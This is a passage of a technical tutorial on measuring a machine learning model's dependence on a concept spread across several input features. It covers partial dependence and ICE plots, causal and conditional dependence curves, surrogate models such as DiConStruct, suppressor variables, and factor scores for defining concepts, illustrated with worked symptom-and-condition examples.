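# How to Measure a Model's Dependence on a Concept Spread Over Many Input Features

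## Partial dependence plots and what they miss when a condition shows in many symptoms

A partial dependence plot is a graph of how a machine learning model's average prediction changes as one input varies. For a model that predicts heart disease from patient records, for example, the plot can show how predicted risk changes with age. Friedman introduced the plot in *Greedy function approximation* (2001) to interpret models that are too complicated to read directly.

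A partial dependence plot has an input on its horizontal axis, but many questions are about something that no single input records. A doctor may ask how a prediction depends on how depressed a patient is, when the model receives separate answers about sleep, appetite, mood and energy, all of which depression affects. The doctor can draw one plot per answer, but together these plots do not show how the prediction depends on depression. In some models, every one of them is flat even though the prediction depends strongly on depression.

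### Models, features and concepts

*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as a function learned from data that takes a set of features and returns a value for a target. A feature is one input column, such as age or the result of a stress test. The target is the quantity of interest, and a prediction is the value the function returns for a particular case. The paper's running example has 270 patients and 13 features, and the target is whether a patient has heart disease. A prediction can be a category or a probability. Partial dependence plots average predictions, so for a yes-or-no target they normally use the probability.

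Wright and colleagues use "model" for the function and "learner" for the algorithm that finds it. A partial dependence plot describes the function, so it shows how the model's predictions change with age, which may differ from how age affects patients.

A concept is a property that people reason with and that several features reflect, whether or not it is an input itself. Those features are its indicators. For example, poor sleep and low mood are indicators of depression. A concept dependence curve plots the average prediction against the amount of the concept, under a stated rule for what changes along with it. Researchers already draw similar graphs. *Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration* (2026), for example, plots a model's predicted probability against its score for each of five learned concepts and draws a smoothed curve through the points.

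### How a partial dependence plot works

Let f be the model. Split its features into the one of interest, s, and all the rest, r. The partial dependence of f on s is

PD(s) = E[f(s, R)],

where E stands for the average and R varies as the remaining features vary across all cases, whatever the value of s. With N cases in the data, the estimate is

PD(s) ≈ (1/N) × [f(s, r₁) + f(s, r₂) + … + f(s, r_N)],

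in which r₁ is everything the data hold about the first case except the chosen feature, and so on. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, describe the calculation for age in these steps:

1. Set age to 20 in every patient's record and leave the other entries alone.
2. Run the model on the altered records.
3. Average the predictions.
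4. Repeat for 30, 40 and so on up to 80, and join the averages into a curve.

The method treats the model as a black box, so it works with any model. But it requires one full pass over the data for each point on the grid, according to *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn.

Padmanabhan and colleagues apply a partial dependence plot to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, which they fitted to 1,189 heart disease records. They plot predicted risk against ST depression, a change in the electrocardiogram during exercise that suggests poor blood supply to the heart. Predicted risk rises slowly while ST depression is mild, rises steeply beyond 2 millimetres, and levels off at about 0.7 beyond 3 millimetres. A single importance score for the feature would not show this shape.

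Averaging also hides differences between cases, so Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing the separate curves that go into the average. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the prediction for one case as the chosen feature runs through the grid while that case's other features keep their observed values. In the notation above, the ICE curve of the first case is f(s, r₁). The partial dependence curve is the average of all N ICE curves.

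In their first example, they simulated 1,000 cases with three independent features. Each unit increase in the second feature lowers the outcome by 5 when the third feature is negative and raises it by 5 otherwise. About half the cases fall into each group, so the two slopes cancel on average. The partial dependence plot of a model fitted to these data is close to a flat line, while the ICE curves split into a rising bundle and a falling one. A similar but less clear pattern appears in data on house prices around Boston. The average curve for the age of the homes in a district is nearly flat, but individual curves drift apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices, and they tend to rise where homes have more rooms. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) warns that a flat average may also hide equal positive and negative effects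 in engineering models.

If the ICE curves diverge or cross, the model contains an interaction, meaning that the feature's effect depends on the value of another feature. Parallel curves indicate no such interaction.

### Three symptoms of one condition

A small artificial example makes the difficulty with concepts exact. Take a condition C and three symptoms, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each symptom mixes the condition with noise of its own:

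xⱼ = 0.8C + 0.6eⱼ, for j = 1, 2, 3.

C and the three noises e₁, e₂ and e₃ are independent standard normal variables. Each symptom therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Any two symptoms have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because they share only C. The model receives the three symptoms but not C.

Model A adds the symptoms up: f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. For the partial dependence on x₁, set x₁ to a value v in every case and average:

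PD(v) = v + E[x₂] + E[x₃] = v + 0 + 0 = v.

The plot is a straight line with slope 1, and the plots for x₂ and x₃ are the same. Now consider the cases in which C has some value c. The noises still average zero among them, so each symptom averages 0.8c and the prediction averages

0.8c + 0.8c + 0.8c = 2.4c.

A one-unit rise in C raises the average prediction by 2.4. (If C produces the symptoms, it makes no difference here whether one compares cases that differ in C or raises C within each case; in real data the two can come apart.)

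Both numbers are correct. A slope of 1 is the effect of changing one symptom while the other two stay fixed, but a change in the condition shifts all three. Adding the three slopes doesn't help, because their sum, 3, is the effect of raising every symptom by a whole unit, and a one-unit rise in C raises each symptom by only 0.8 on average. An analyst who knew that average could multiply each slope by 0.8 and add the results to get 2.4. However, the 0.8 is a fact about patients, and no plot of the model shows it.

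This repair works because Model A is additive: it is a sum of terms that each involve a single feature. Replace it with a model that predicts the product x₁x₂, so that the prediction is high when both symptoms are unusually high or both unusually low. The partial dependence on x₁ is now

PD(v) = E[v × x₂] = v × E[x₂] = 0

for every v. By the same argument the plot for x₂ is flat at zero as well. Someone who looked only at these plots would conclude that the model ignores both symptoms.

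For the condition, write the product out with C = c:

(0.8c + 0.6e₁)(0.8c + 0.6e₂) = 0.64c² + 0.48c·e₁ + 0.48c·e₂ + 0.36e₁e₂.

The second and third terms average zero because each noise does. The last term averages zero because the two noises are independent. This leaves 0.64c², so the average prediction is 0 for cases with an average amount of the condition, 0.64 for cases one unit above or below, and 2.56 for cases two units away. The true curve is a parabola, which rescaling two flat lines cannot produce.

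ICE curves would at least show that x₁ interacts with something. The curve for a case with x₂ = 1.5 is a line with slope 1.5, and the curve for a case with x₂ = −1.5 slopes down just as steeply, so the plot is a fan of lines that cross at zero. The fan does not show that the two symptoms mostly rise and fall together in real patients, and this correlation produces the parabola.

The height of the flat lines is another clue. The model's average prediction across the actual cases is E[x₁x₂] = 0.64, yet both plots are zero everywhere. They differ because the calculation gives everyone the same x₁, which breaks the link between the symptoms. Some of the pairs of values this creates almost never occur in real data, as *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) observes of strongly correlated features.

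### Plotting two symptoms at once

Partial dependence works the same way for a set of features. We fix all the features in the set at chosen values and average over the others. With two features, the result is a surface. For the product model, the surface over x₁ and x₂ is their product, and we can use it to find how the output depends on the condition C. When C = c, the two symptoms average 0.8c each, and the height of the surface at that point is 0.8c × 0.8c = 0.64c². But the reader has to know already that the condition moves patients along the diagonal of the plot, because the surface doesn't mark that path.

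Two-symptom surfaces also fail if the model predicts x₁x₂x₃, the product of three symptoms. With x₁ fixed at v and x₂ at w, the partial dependence is v × w × E[x₃] = 0, so all three surfaces are flat at zero. Given C = c, the noises are independent, so the average prediction is the product of the three averages, 0.8c × 0.8c × 0.8c = 0.512c³. The one-symptom plots are no longer flat. Each has slope 0.64, because the two symptoms that aren't fixed keep their natural pairing and their product averages 0.64. The one-symptom plots therefore show a modest effect that the two-symptom surfaces miss, and none of the six plots shows the cubic curve.

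A dozen symptoms form 66 pairs. With a grid of 20 values per symptom, each pair's surface has 400 points, so plotting every pair takes 26,400 averages, each requiring a pass over the data. As Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) explain in *Woodelf++*, the computation required by the usual method grows with the square of the number of features and with the square of the number of grid values. Their algorithm largely removes this obstacle for models built from decision trees. On a dataset of 400,000 rows, it draws one- and two-feature plots up to five orders of magnitude faster than scikit-learn and computes the interaction values for every subset of features in five minutes.

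Even with faster computation, each surface moves only two symptoms and leaves the other ten at their observed values, while the condition moves all twelve. If Model A had twelve symptoms instead of three, a one-unit rise in C would raise the average prediction by 12 × 0.8 = 9.6, but a two-symptom surface could show a rise of at most 1.6. A plot that moved all twelve symptoms independently would need 20¹² grid points, about four quadrillion, and nobody could look at it. The scikit-learn documentation gives the limits of human perception as the reason for keeping to one or two features. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, likewise consider two-feature plots a possible way to examine a group only when it has few features. With very many features, they say, even the single-feature plots become too numerous to compute and interpret.

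Most of those four quadrillion points are irrelevant to the question. As a condition goes from mild to severe, its symptoms follow a path, or at most a narrow band, through the space of possible symptom combinations. The curve needs only the model's predictions there.

### When a severity score is already an input

Sometimes the model receives the symptoms already reduced to a single number. In *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data*, Fokkema and Strobl (2019) analyse data on 682 people from a Dutch study who had a depressive disorder at the start. The target is whether they still had a depressive disorder two years later, as about half did. The twenty candidate features include IDS, a test score for the severity of depressive symptoms, and the proportion of the previous four years in which the person had symptoms.

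Their fitted model has six short if-then rules, all of which include IDS. In the ordinary partial dependence plots, the predicted probability of continued depression rises with symptom severity (IDS) and duration, and falls with age at onset. A two-feature plot of severity and duration shows the probability rising with both. The model separates the two outcomes only modestly, with an area under the curve of 0.641 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the plots are better evidence of how the model behaves than of how depression progresses.

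An ordinary partial dependence plot is enough here for a question about severity. The score is the model's only information about how severe a person's depressive symptoms are, so changing the score changes all of that information. The analyst doesn't have to decide how a dozen symptoms should change together, because the test has already combined them.

These plots still need care because, as Fokkema and Strobl warn, they average over interactions. Their own model has interactions. Its highest-weighted rule applies only to people who score above 10 on IDS and also had symptoms for more than 26.3% of the time, so crossing 10 does not trigger the rule for someone with a short history. Another problem arises if a model receives both the score and some of the symptoms behind it. An ordinary plot would then raise the score and leave those symptoms unchanged, which is the same problem as with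 Model A.

### The order of the work

If the inputs don't include a score like the one the test provided in the depression study, the analyst has to construct one. This takes four steps, each of which depends on the choices made in earlier steps.

1. Choose the question. "How does the prediction depend on the condition?" may ask for a comparison between patients who have more and less of it, or for what would happen if the condition changed in the same patient.
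2. Measure the concept. In the example C is known by construction. In practice the analyst needs a number that stands for the amount of the concept in each case, and this number also fixes the units of the horizontal axis.
3. Move the concept. This requires a rule for how all its indicators change when the amount changes, which is the part that the three values of 0.8 play in the example. The model's predictions, averaged at each amount, then give the curve.
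4. Check the curve. The altered inputs should resemble cases that actually occur, and the method should recover a known answer before anyone relies on it for an unknown one. The three-symptom models provide two such answers, 2.4c for the sum and 0.64c² for the product.

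## Choosing what should change when the concept changes

Patients with depression are more likely than others to take an antidepressant. Suppose a risk model receives both the symptoms and the prescription as inputs. Anyone who plots its prediction against the severity of depression has to decide whether the prescription should change with the symptoms or stay fixed. Both choices are legitimate, and they can produce different curves from the same model and data.

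### Four rules for what changes

The model's prediction is f(X, R), where X is the set of inputs that indicate the condition and R is the rest of the inputs. We assume for now that every case has a known amount C of the condition.

The indicators-only curve changes the indicators and leaves the other inputs alone:

A(c) = E[f(X′, R)].

Here X′ follows the distribution of the indicators among cases with C = c, while R follows its distribution across all cases, independently of X′. This is partial dependence for the whole group of indicators, plotted against the amount of the condition.

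The conditional curve alters no inputs. It averages the predictions for the cases that really have the amount c:

B(c) = E[f(X, R) | C = c].

The causal curve sets the condition to c in every case and lets the consequences follow:

T(c) = E[f(X, R) | do(C = c)].

The notation do(C = c) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means that an outside intervention sets C to c, whereas conditioning on C = c selects the cases where C already has that value. The intervention changes the inputs that C affects, but not those that affect C or only share a cause with it.

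The direct curve also sets the condition and lets the indicators respond, but it holds the condition's other consequences fixed:

D(c) = E[f(X*, R)],

where X* stands for the values that a case's indicators would take if its condition were c and its other inputs stayed as observed. The gap between the causal curve and the direct curve is the part of the dependence that runs through those other consequences, such as the antidepressant.

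### A fourth input for Model A

Model A adds up three symptoms, each equal to 0.8C plus noise. Give it a fourth input, x₄, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let x₄ have a correlation of 0.5 with C and be independent of the symptoms among patients with the same C. The model is now

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄.

Among patients with C = c, the three symptoms still add up to 2.4c on average, and x₄ averages 0.5c. The indicators-only curve moves the symptoms and leaves x₄ at its overall average of 0:

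A(c) = 2.4c + 0 = 2.4c.

The conditional curve compares real patients, and these differ in x₄ too:

B(c) = 2.4c + 0.5c = 2.9c.

The causal curve depends on why x₄ and the condition are correlated. Suppose x₄ is the dose of a medication that doctors prescribe for the condition. A one-unit rise in C then raises the dose by 0.5 on average, and the slope is 2.9. Now suppose x₄ is age, and older people are more prone to the condition. Making a patient more ill does not make the patient older, so only the symptoms change and the slope is 2.4. The direct curve has a slope of 2.4 in both cases, because it holds the dose fixed in the first and age does not change in the second.

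| Curve | Slope if x₄ is a medication | Slope if x₄ is age |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators-only | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Conditional | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Causal | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Direct | 2.4 | 2.4 |

More data on these variables would not help an analyst choose between the two columns, because with normally distributed variables, "the condition raises x₄" and "x₄ raises the condition" can produce exactly the same joint distribution. The analyst needs outside knowledge to determine which one is true.

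The same uncertainty can affect the indicators. Poor sleep may cause depression as well as result from it. If x₁ were only a cause of C, and its correlation with C were still 0.8, setting C would not change x₁. The three symptoms would then add 1.6 to the causal slope instead of 2.4, while the indicators-only and conditional curves would stay the same.

In the table the indicators-only and direct slopes agree, but they differ if the medication relieves the symptoms. Let each symptom be C − 0.4x₄ plus noise, with x₄ averaging 0.5c among patients with C = c. A symptom then averages c − 0.2c = 0.8c, as before, and the indicators-only slope is still 2.4. The direct curve holds the dose fixed as C rises, so each symptom rises by a full unit per unit of C and the slope is 3. On the causal curve the dose rises too, so the slope is 2.9. The medication route contributes −0.1 because the higher dose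 adds 0.5 to the model's output directly and subtracts 0.6 by relieving the three symptoms.

### Comparing real cases or altering the inputs

According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), when features are highly correlated, importance measures that use conditional distributions often give drastically different results from those that use marginal distributions. The difference between the conditional and indicators-only curves is one example of this.

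Much of the argument concerns Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known. To calculate it, the analyst needs a rule for features not yet known. The analyst can average over their values in all cases, or only in cases that match the known features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for averaging over all cases.

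Their main example is a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. Both inputs are 0 or 1, and in the data they are always equal. If the analyst averages only over cases that match the inputs held fixed, the ignored input still receives a Shapley value of 1/4 when both inputs are 1. Averaging over all cases gives it a value of zero.

The same thing can happen with a condition. A model that returns only x₄ ignores every symptom, so its indicators-only curve is flat. Its conditional curve still has a slope of 0.5, because patients with more of the condition have higher values of x₄.

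Janzing and colleagues also distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the model. The entered numbers cause the output, regardless of what causes what in the patient. An analyst can therefore change them and make a causal statement about the model without any medical theory, which is an advantage of the indicators-only curve. The causal curve concerns a change in the patient, so it needs a theory of what the condition does.

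*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over whether an unused input should receive credit for "indirect influence", as it does under the conditional method. Adler and colleagues consider such credit a good thing, while Merrick and Taly call it paradoxical. An auditor may well agree with Adler and colleagues, since a model that never receives a diagnosis can still score diagnosed patients differently because it receives their medication, and the conditional curve would reveal this. According to the same paper, both kinds of method have serious drawbacks. Conditional methods require a further model of how the features are related, and interventional methods feed the predictor inputs unlike its training data.

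*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates both problems with 200 points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁. Partial dependence at x₁ = 0.3 averages the model's output over the whole range of x₂, although the real cases near x₁ = 0.3 all have x₂ close to 0.3. A flexible model such as a regression tree had no training cases for the other combinations, so its output there is unreliable. A conditional plot avoids this problem by averaging only over the nearby cases, but it mixes the effect of x₂ into the curve for x₁, as a regression does when it omits a relevant variable. This mixing accounts for the extra 0.5 in the conditional slope of 2.9.

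Apley's alternative, the accumulated local effects plot, takes cases that already have x₁ near some value, moves x₁ slightly in each, and averages the changes in the prediction. It then adds up these average changes from the lowest value of x₁ to the highest.

To apply the idea to a concept, we take patients with C near c, raise their symptoms by the amounts that go with a small increase in C, and leave x₄ unchanged. In the four-input model, the average prediction changes at a rate of 2.4 everywhere, so the accumulated curve has the same slope as the indicators-only curve. Computing it doesn't require giving severe symptoms to patients whose other inputs belong to mild cases. If the symptoms interact with x₄, though, the two curves can differ.

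### Causal Dependence Plots

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) considers a third possibility besides marginal and conditional averages, in which the unknown features respond causally to the ones that the analyst sets. A feature then receives credit for its indirect effects as well as its direct ones. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, bring the same idea to curves. They add an auxiliary causal model, which describes how the inputs affect one another and has no part in making the predictions. The steps are:

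1. Write down the causal model, with an equation for each input that responds to the variable of interest.
2. Choose a dataset of cases and a grid of values for that variable.
3. For each case and each grid value, use the causal model to work out what all the inputs would have been.
4. Run the original predictor on those inputs.
5. Join the predictions for each case into an individual curve, and average the curves.

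In step 3, each case keeps the part of its inputs that the condition doesn't explain. For example, a patient with C = 1 has symptoms of 1.1, 0.5 and 0.8 and a medication dose of 0.2, and the four-input model predicts 2.6. In the equations, the condition contributes 0.8 to each symptom and 0.5 to the dose, which leaves 0.3, −0.3 and 0 for the symptoms and −0.3 for the dose. If C changes to 2 and these leftovers stay the same, the symptoms become 1.9, 1.3 and 1.6, the dose becomes 0.7, and the prediction rises by 2.9 to 5.5. If x₄ were age instead of the dose, it would stay at 0.2 and the prediction would be 5.0.

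Loftus and colleagues call the average of such curves a total dependence plot. For a natural direct dependence plot, they change the variable of interest but keep everything it affects at its observed values. They prove that this plot is identical to an ordinary partial dependence plot with its ICE curves. Partial dependence therefore always has a causal meaning, but only for the model's output.

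Their motivating example concerns parental income P, school funding F and graduates' average starting salary S. They simulate P between 0 and 1.5 and set

F = 2P³ + noise and S = F − P² + noise.

Higher income raises funding, which raises salaries, but higher income lowers salaries if funding stays the same. From the lowest income to the highest, the average salary rises by 4.5 when funding changes with income and falls by 2.25 when funding is held fixed.

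They then train a random forest to predict salary from income and funding. Its partial dependence plot for income is nearly flat over much of the range, especially below P = 1. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that income hardly matters to the model. The total dependence plot rises much more strongly and is closer to the true total effect. Accumulated local effects and Shapley plots for the same forest look like the partial dependence plot because they also don't account for how funding changes with income.

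The forest also gets the direct effect wrong. Its prediction rises with income at fixed funding, but the true salary falls. Although the plot describes the forest correctly, anyone who took it as a finding about salaries would get the sign wrong.

The sign can also depend on the choice of curve. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on data from human cells to predict the level of one signalling protein, p44/42, from the levels of others. As the level of the protein PKA increases, the prediction falls overall if the other inputs stay fixed and rises if they respond as the causal model specifies.

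A concept usually isn't an input to the predictor. Loftus and colleagues allow for this with what they call a causal bridge, where the causal model still includes the concept and its effects on the inputs. The total dependence plot then works as before. But if the concept causes all its indicators, their direct plot is useless, because it resets every consequence of the concept, including the indicators. The predictor's inputs never change, so the plot is flat for any model. The direct curve D(c) avoids this by letting the indicators respond and holding only the other consequences fixed.

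The main weakness of the method is the causal model, since a wrong one gives a wrong curve even for an accurate predictor. In one simulation by Loftus and colleagues, X affects two intermediate variables:

M₁ = X³/2 + noise, M₂ = X³/4 + noise, and Y = M₁² + M₂² − X²/2 + noise.

They repeat the analysis with one arrow in the causal model reversed, so that M₁ affects X instead of X affecting M₁. Setting X then doesn't change M₁. The average of Y should contain X⁶/4 from M₁ and X⁶/16 from M₂, but the X⁶/4 is now missing, which removes four-fifths of the X⁶ term, the steepest in the average.

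When the direction of an arrow is uncertain, the analyst can draw the curve for each plausible causal model and show the range. Loftus and colleagues do this with breast cancer data, where an algorithm for inferring causal structure could not determine whether cell size affects cell shape or the reverse. Their three candidate models give noticeably different total dependence plots for cell shape. For the four-input model, an analyst unsure whether x₄ responds to the condition would report a slope between 2.4 and 2.9.

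### DiConStruct and the cost of a surrogate

Causal Dependence Plots run the original predictor on every altered case. This requires equations for the individual inputs, which nobody can write down for the pixels of a photograph. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate the first and calculates the effects of concepts within the surrogate.

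DiConStruct needs examples with concept labels, such as "suspicious device" for an online purchase, and a graph of which concepts affect which others and the score. The graph can come from experts or from an algorithm that infers it from data. The surrogate has two parts:

- A neural network converts each input into one background value per concept. Training pushes these values towards being statistically independent of one another.
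- A causal model calculates each concept's probability from its own background value and from the concepts that the graph lists as its causes. It then calculates the score from the concepts that point to it. Contributions add up on the log-odds scale.

Both parts are trained together to match the concept labels and the original model's scores while keeping the background values independent. To find a concept's effect in one case, Moreira and colleagues set the concept to present or absent and recalculate the score. They call the change in score a total concept effect, but it is a direct effect in this report's terms because they hold the predictions for the other concepts fixed.

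Moreira and colleagues state two conditions for a valid causal explanation. The background values must be independent, because any dependence between them would indicate that the graph is missing a cause. The concepts must also be complete, meaning they fully account for the original model's scores.

If the concepts are incomplete, a surrogate's slope can differ from the causal effect, as in the four-input model. Suppose x₄ is age, and a surrogate receives C as its only concept. The best prediction of the model's output from C is 2.9C, so the surrogate learns a slope of 2.9. Using this conditional slope as the causal effect of C would be wrong, because the causal effect is 2.4. If age is added as a second concept, the best prediction becomes 2.4C + x₄, and the slope on C equals the causal effect.

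Moreira and colleagues use fidelity, defined as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two scores, to measure how closely the surrogate follows the original model. They tested one version with a fixed weight for each link in the graph and another with weights that vary from case to case. For a neural network that identifies warblers in photographs of birds, fidelity was 94.3% with fixed weights and 98.8% with varying weights. For a network that detects fraud, fidelity was 96.6% and 99.3%, respectively.

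The higher figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the version with varying weights receives the original model's score as an input. Moreira and colleagues attribute its advantage to this. A surrogate given that score can reproduce it even if the concepts explain little.

Fidelity also measures a surrogate's agreement with the original model on unaltered cases, but measuring a concept's effect requires altering them. Moreira and colleagues compare two surrogates of the same fraud network, both with fidelity above 90%. The effects of removing a given concept are clustered around a single value in one surrogate but spread across the whole range from −1 to 1 in the other. Fidelity alone is not enough to determine which of these conflicting results is closer to the truth. When the input itself can be edited to add or remove the concept, the original model can score the edited version,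 which avoids this problem.

### Why dependence in a model is not evidence about the disease

A model can depend on an input that has no relation to the outcome at all. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a simple case. The outcome is z, which is either −1 or 1. The first input is z plus a disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone:

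x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η.

The second input, x₂, contains no information about z, so a model that used it alone could do no better than chance. But a model that calculates x₁ − x₂ removes the disturbance and recovers z perfectly. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. In medicine, x₁ might be a blood marker that rises with both a disease and dehydration, and x₂ a measure of dehydration.

The partial dependence on x₂ is

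PD(v) = E[x₁] − v = −v,

since x₁ averages zero. The plot slopes steadily downwards, and a reader might conclude that dehydration protects against the disease. In fact the two are unrelated. Among real cases with x₂ = v, by contrast, x₁ averages v as well, so the conditional curve is v − v = 0.

Wilming and colleagues derive the same contrast for a more general version in which the disturbances in the two inputs can have any correlation. The partial dependence on the suppressor disappears only when that correlation is zero. Permutation importance, LIME and several other popular methods also give the suppressor some importance. The model's weight on the suppressor can be more than twice its weight on the informative input.

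The downward slope of the partial dependence curve correctly describes the model, even though it fails the standard of Wilming and colleagues, who count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. The conditional curve meets that standard. But if a faulty instrument added 1 to every dehydration reading, every prediction would fall by 1, and an engineer who had looked only at the conditional curve would not expect the drop.

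If dehydration is the concept and x₂ is its only indicator, the indicators-only curve has a slope of −1. The causal curve is flat because real dehydration also raises the blood marker, and the two changes cancel. The direct curve, which holds the marker fixed, also has a slope of −1. None of these slopes measures dehydration's effect on the disease, which is zero by construction.

Of the four, the conditional curve is closest to the outcome data. If the analyst computes the concept score from the model's own inputs and the model's probabilities are accurate, the curve equals the actual outcome rate at each score. Even then, it shows only an association, and a flat curve can also mislead. Wilming and colleagues study only a linear problem, but they cite Grömping (2020), which found that conditional plots can mislead when features interact.

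### Which curve answers which question

The purpose of the analysis usually determines the rule. In an audit, the rule may also depend on the law. Loftus and colleagues note that a regulator may have to allow differences that arise along some causal paths and forbid those that arise along others. The auditor then needs a curve that separates the effects of these paths.

| Purpose | Question | Curve | What the analyst needs |
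|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Does the model use the symptoms of the condition, and in what way? | Indicators-only | Realistic symptom values for each amount of the condition |
| Debugging | What happens if the symptom questionnaire starts to read too high? | Indicators-only, with the symptoms shifted by the size of the error | The size of the error in each symptom |
| Audit | Do patients with more of the condition receive higher scores? | Conditional | Enough real cases at each amount |
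| Audit | How would scores change if patients' condition changed, along with everything that follows from it? | Causal | A defensible causal model |
| Audit | How much of that change remains if their medication stays the same? | Direct | A causal model that includes the medication |
| Clinical plausibility | Do predictions rise with severity as outcomes do? | Conditional, beside the observed outcome rates | Outcome data for the same patients |
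| Clinical plausibility | Does the model respond to a worsening of the condition as a doctor would expect? | Causal | A causal model that doctors accept |
| Research on the disease | Does the condition cause the outcome? | None of the four | A study of the outcome itself |

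## Defining the concept and measuring it

Plotting the four curves requires knowing the amount C of the condition in every case. Real data contain only the condition's indicators and sometimes a diagnosis, so the analyst has to compute a number, called a concept score, to use in place of C. Two reasonable scores can give different curves for the same model.

### Causes of symptoms and sums of parts

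In the three-symptom example, the condition causes the symptoms. They correlate because they share that cause, and an analyst who drops one of them still measures the same condition with the other two, only less precisely. In an index of socioeconomic status made from income, education and occupation, the parts determine the index, and the index does not affect them. The parts need not correlate, and dropping education would change what the index measures.

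This matters for the curve because a cause moves its indicators in a definite pattern, whereas an index can rise by the same amount through different changes in its inputs. When C rises by one unit, each symptom rises by 0.8 on average. Suppose instead that the concept is an index, the average of three independent standard normal inputs, and that the model returns only the first input. Raising either the first or the second input by 3 raises the index by 1, but the prediction rises by 3 in the first case and doesn't change in the second. Cases that are one unit higher on the index are on average one unit higher on each input, so the conditional curve has a slope of 1. That slope is a fair comparison of groups, but the effect of raising the index by one unit is undefined until someone specifies which inputs change and by how much.

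### Choosing the indicators

The simplest method is to ask experts for a list of indicators. This requires only their knowledge and time, but data cannot settle every dispute about what belongs on the list. One well-known questionnaire on life satisfaction includes an item about wanting to change almost nothing if one could live one's life over. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, consider whether an absence of regret belongs in the measure to be a conceptual question. The list also affects which inputs change. If an expert lists an antidepressant prescription as an indicator of depression, computing the indicators-only curve will involve changing prescriptions along with symptoms.

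Without an expert to define the groups, the analyst can group variables that correlate. Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019), in *Concept Tree*, tried both expert groups and correlation-based groups on 134 monthly indicators of the US economy. They took the expert groups from the database's documentation, which sorts the indicators into eight categories such as housing and prices. For the correlation-based groups, they put two variables together only if the absolute value of their correlation was at least 0.9. They then trained a decision tree to imitate a random forest that predicts whether unemployment will fall. Each split in the tree could use variables from only one group.

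When each branching could combine up to three tests, the tree with expert groups agreed with the forest on 76% of new cases, the tree with correlation groups on 75%, and a tree without groups on 72%. With single tests, the ungrouped tree agreed most often, at 74%, compared with 71% and 65% for the two grouped trees. Results varied by several points between test sets, and Renard and colleagues draw no final conclusion about which tree is best. The groups did not reduce accuracy much, and they let an economist read the tree by topic.

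A threshold of 0.9 would fail in the three-symptom example, because the symptoms correlate at only 0.64 and each would end up in its own group. A lower threshold would group them together, but it could also admit variables that correlate with them for other reasons, such as a medication. Even a correct group only identifies which variables belong together, and doesn't measure how much of the concept is present in each case.

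### Sum scores and factor models

A sum score adds up the indicators, after reversing any that fall as the concept rises. The indicators must be on comparable scales, or the one with the largest numbers dominates. The sum also gives a weak indicator as much weight as a strong one.

A factor model estimates how strong each indicator is. For standardised indicators, its equation is

xⱼ = λⱼC + εⱼ,

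where C is a latent variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and εⱼ is the part of indicator j that C does not explain. The coefficient λⱼ is the indicator's loading. It is the average change in the indicator when C rises by one standard deviation, and here it also equals the correlation between the two. In the three-symptom example every loading is 0.8.

The analyst can estimate the loadings without ever observing C. If the errors are independent of one another, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. Three symptoms give three such products, and solving for the first loading gives

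λ₁² = (0.64 × 0.64) / 0.64 = 0.64, so λ₁ = 0.8.

No partial dependence plot could provide this fact about patients. Two symptoms would not be enough, because a single correlation cannot determine two loadings.

With four indicators the data can also contradict the model. If all four depend on one latent variable, then

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃,

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first two, because each product equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. If two of the indicators belong to one latent variable and two to another, only one of the three possible equalities generally holds. Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables*, use these constraints to sort indicators into groups that share a single cause. Their algorithm requires at least three indicators per latent variable and assumes that the indicators depend on it linearly. Its main practical weakness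 is the number of tests it performs in sequence, which may limit confidence in the result.

Principal components analysis, which finds the combination of inputs with the greatest variance, is a common substitute. Silva and colleagues object that it assumes too little to identify latent causes. Supervised dimension reduction instead looks for combinations related to the prediction.

A factor score weights each indicator by its loading divided by its error variance. It can be only slightly more accurate than a plain sum. In simulations from *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (Song and Hong, 2026), with loadings between 0.60 and 0.81, the squared correlation with the latent variable was 0.80 for the sum score and 0.818 for the factor score. When three indicators have equal loadings, the two scores rank patients identically.

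Errors in a factor model carry over into its factor scores. For instance, two similarly worded questions can share an error, which the factor score then includes as if it were part of the concept. Song and Hong's factor model fitted their personality data poorly by the usual standards, and networks given sum scores predicted slightly better than networks given factor scores. They do not treat this small difference in one dataset as a finding, but it is a reason to draw the curve with both scores when the fit is poor.

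### Scores from labels and learned concepts

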